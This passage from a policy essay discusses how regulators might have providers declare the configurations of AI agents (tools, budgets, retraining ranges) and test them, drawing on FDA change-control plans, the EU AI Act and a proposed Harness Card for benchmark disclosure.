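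The tester shouldn't try to reduce testing further by choosing the best model first and then the best scaffold for it. On the office tasks, GLM-5.2 was the best of the eight models in Codex, and Codex was also its best scaffold. A tester who started in Codex would have stopped at GLM-5.2's score of 0.887 and missed the 0.923 that Claude Opus 4.8 scored in Claude Code.

The strongest configuration is the right one for finding dangerous abilities, but an agent may be least reliable in its weakest configurations. With the smallest budget, the purchasing agent might run out of tokens after placing an order but before recording it, then order the same bolts again the next day. A reliability test therefore needs to include some of the weakest configurations as well.

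This approach also discourages providers from declaring more than they need. A firm that declares a browser in case a customer wants one has to pass the tests with the browser switched on. If it leaves the browser out, the tests are easier, but it needs another assessment if a customer later wants a browser.

### Retraining within the range

The purchasing agent's declaration allows the firm to retrain the adapter. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered whether a developer could predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and prepare for that before release. They knew of no technique that could do this and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. With deep learning, developers generally can't be sure of predicting how a model will change before they see the new data.

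This is a strong objection to approving the effects of retraining in advance. The FDA avoids it by approving the test instead. The manufacturer retrains the model, runs the tests in its plan, and doesn't release the new version if it fails them because of the planned change. Nobody has to predict the result, because the manufacturer measures it before any patient is affected.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan allows accuracy to fall by two percentage points, and each round of retraining lowers it by one. Each version would pass a comparison with the one before it, but the third retrained version would fail a comparison with the original. For the AI Act, CERRE suggests a similar safeguard, a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though this would mean more work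 for providers.

Tests can still miss abilities nobody planned for. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer needs a new application before it can add this use to the device's official description.

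The trigger in that example is the manufacturer's wish to claim the new ability. But an agent might use a new ability even if its provider doesn't advertise it, so tests after retraining should cover more than the agent's ordinary work. For an adapter trained on a few thousand orders, a short set of general tests would probably be enough. A long round of reinforcement learning should count as a change outside the range.

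Even a planned improvement can disrupt another company's product. In CERRE's hospital case, a better risk score disrupted the alarm system that relied on it. So the provider should also have to warn anyone whose system uses the agent's output.

### Tools that users add, and published weights

A provider can promise a fixed set of tools only if it can stop customers from adding others. When the agent runs on the provider's servers, the scaffold can block calls to any tool that isn't on the list, just as it blocks orders above €5,000. If customers run the scaffold themselves, they can edit the code to remove the block.

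An agent with a command line is hard to describe in a declaration, even when it runs on the provider's servers, because it can write new tools for itself. A list of its tools therefore reveals little about what it can do. The declaration would have to specify what the agent can reach, such as particular folders, websites and machines, and the provider would have to enforce those limits outside the model.

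Published weights have no fixed configuration, so a developer's declaration would describe only one of the many agents that people might build around them. The developer can leave a safety margin, but it can't keep anyone within a declared range of configurations.

A company that builds a hosted product on published weights is in a better position to declare a configuration, because it controls the finished agent. The rule could therefore cover the $40 million firm whose agent finds flaws in computer networks, even though a law based on company size would miss that firm. But this would work only if the firm sold the agent as an online service, because customers who ran the software themselves could change the configuration the day they received it.

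### Requiring disclosure without approval

A lighter rule would require providers to disclose the scaffold they used in a test but not to get it approved. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for anyone who publishes an agent's benchmark score, with seven groups of fields: the environment the agent runs in, its tools, the information the model sees, the rules for the loop, the logs, the checks on its work, and its permissions. The card for the full scaffold in their experiment lists limits of 50 steps, 120 seconds per step, 32,000 tokens in the model's context, and three attempts at a failed tool call.

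A card like this would let someone else repeat the test. It would also help a firm that builds on a model see whether its tools or budget exceed what the developer tried. But Zhang and colleagues designed it for comparing research results, and they accept that disclosure alone may not stop someone from picking a scaffold to get the score they want. Each card also describes only one configuration, while a provider that changes its agent every week would need to declare ranges.

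Companies compete on their scaffolds and may not want to publish the details. The FDA deals with a similar concern by reviewing the full plan and leaving trade secrets out of the public summary. It still recommends that the summary describe the planned changes, the tests, and how users will learn about each change. A regulator of agents could do the same.

### Which agents the rule would suit

The rule would work best for an agent that does a narrow job on its provider's servers. The purchasing agent fits well because the firm can enforce every limit in the declaration and a tester can write a realistic set of orders. A hosted recruiting agent would also fit, and the declaration would add fairly little work because the AI Act will require a conformity assessment of the agent anyway.

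A general assistant is much harder to assess, because no tester can list all the jobs that people will give it. Medical regulators face a similar difficulty. All six example devices in the FDA's guidance have narrow medical uses, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI. Its discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

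A declaration for a hosted general assistant could still cap the assistant's budget and limit what it can access, and a tester could check its strongest configuration for dangerous abilities. But nobody could certify that the assistant does every job well.

The EU's AI Office has too few staff to test every hosted agent. It could let firms test their own agents for ordinary reliability, and require outside testing for dangerous abilities only when the declared tools or budget go beyond what the model's developer has tested. The purchasing agent would not need outside testing unless the firm gave it a tool the developer had never tested, such as a command line. The agent for finding network flaws would probably need it from the first day, because its builder has fine-tuned the weights and added specialised tools.
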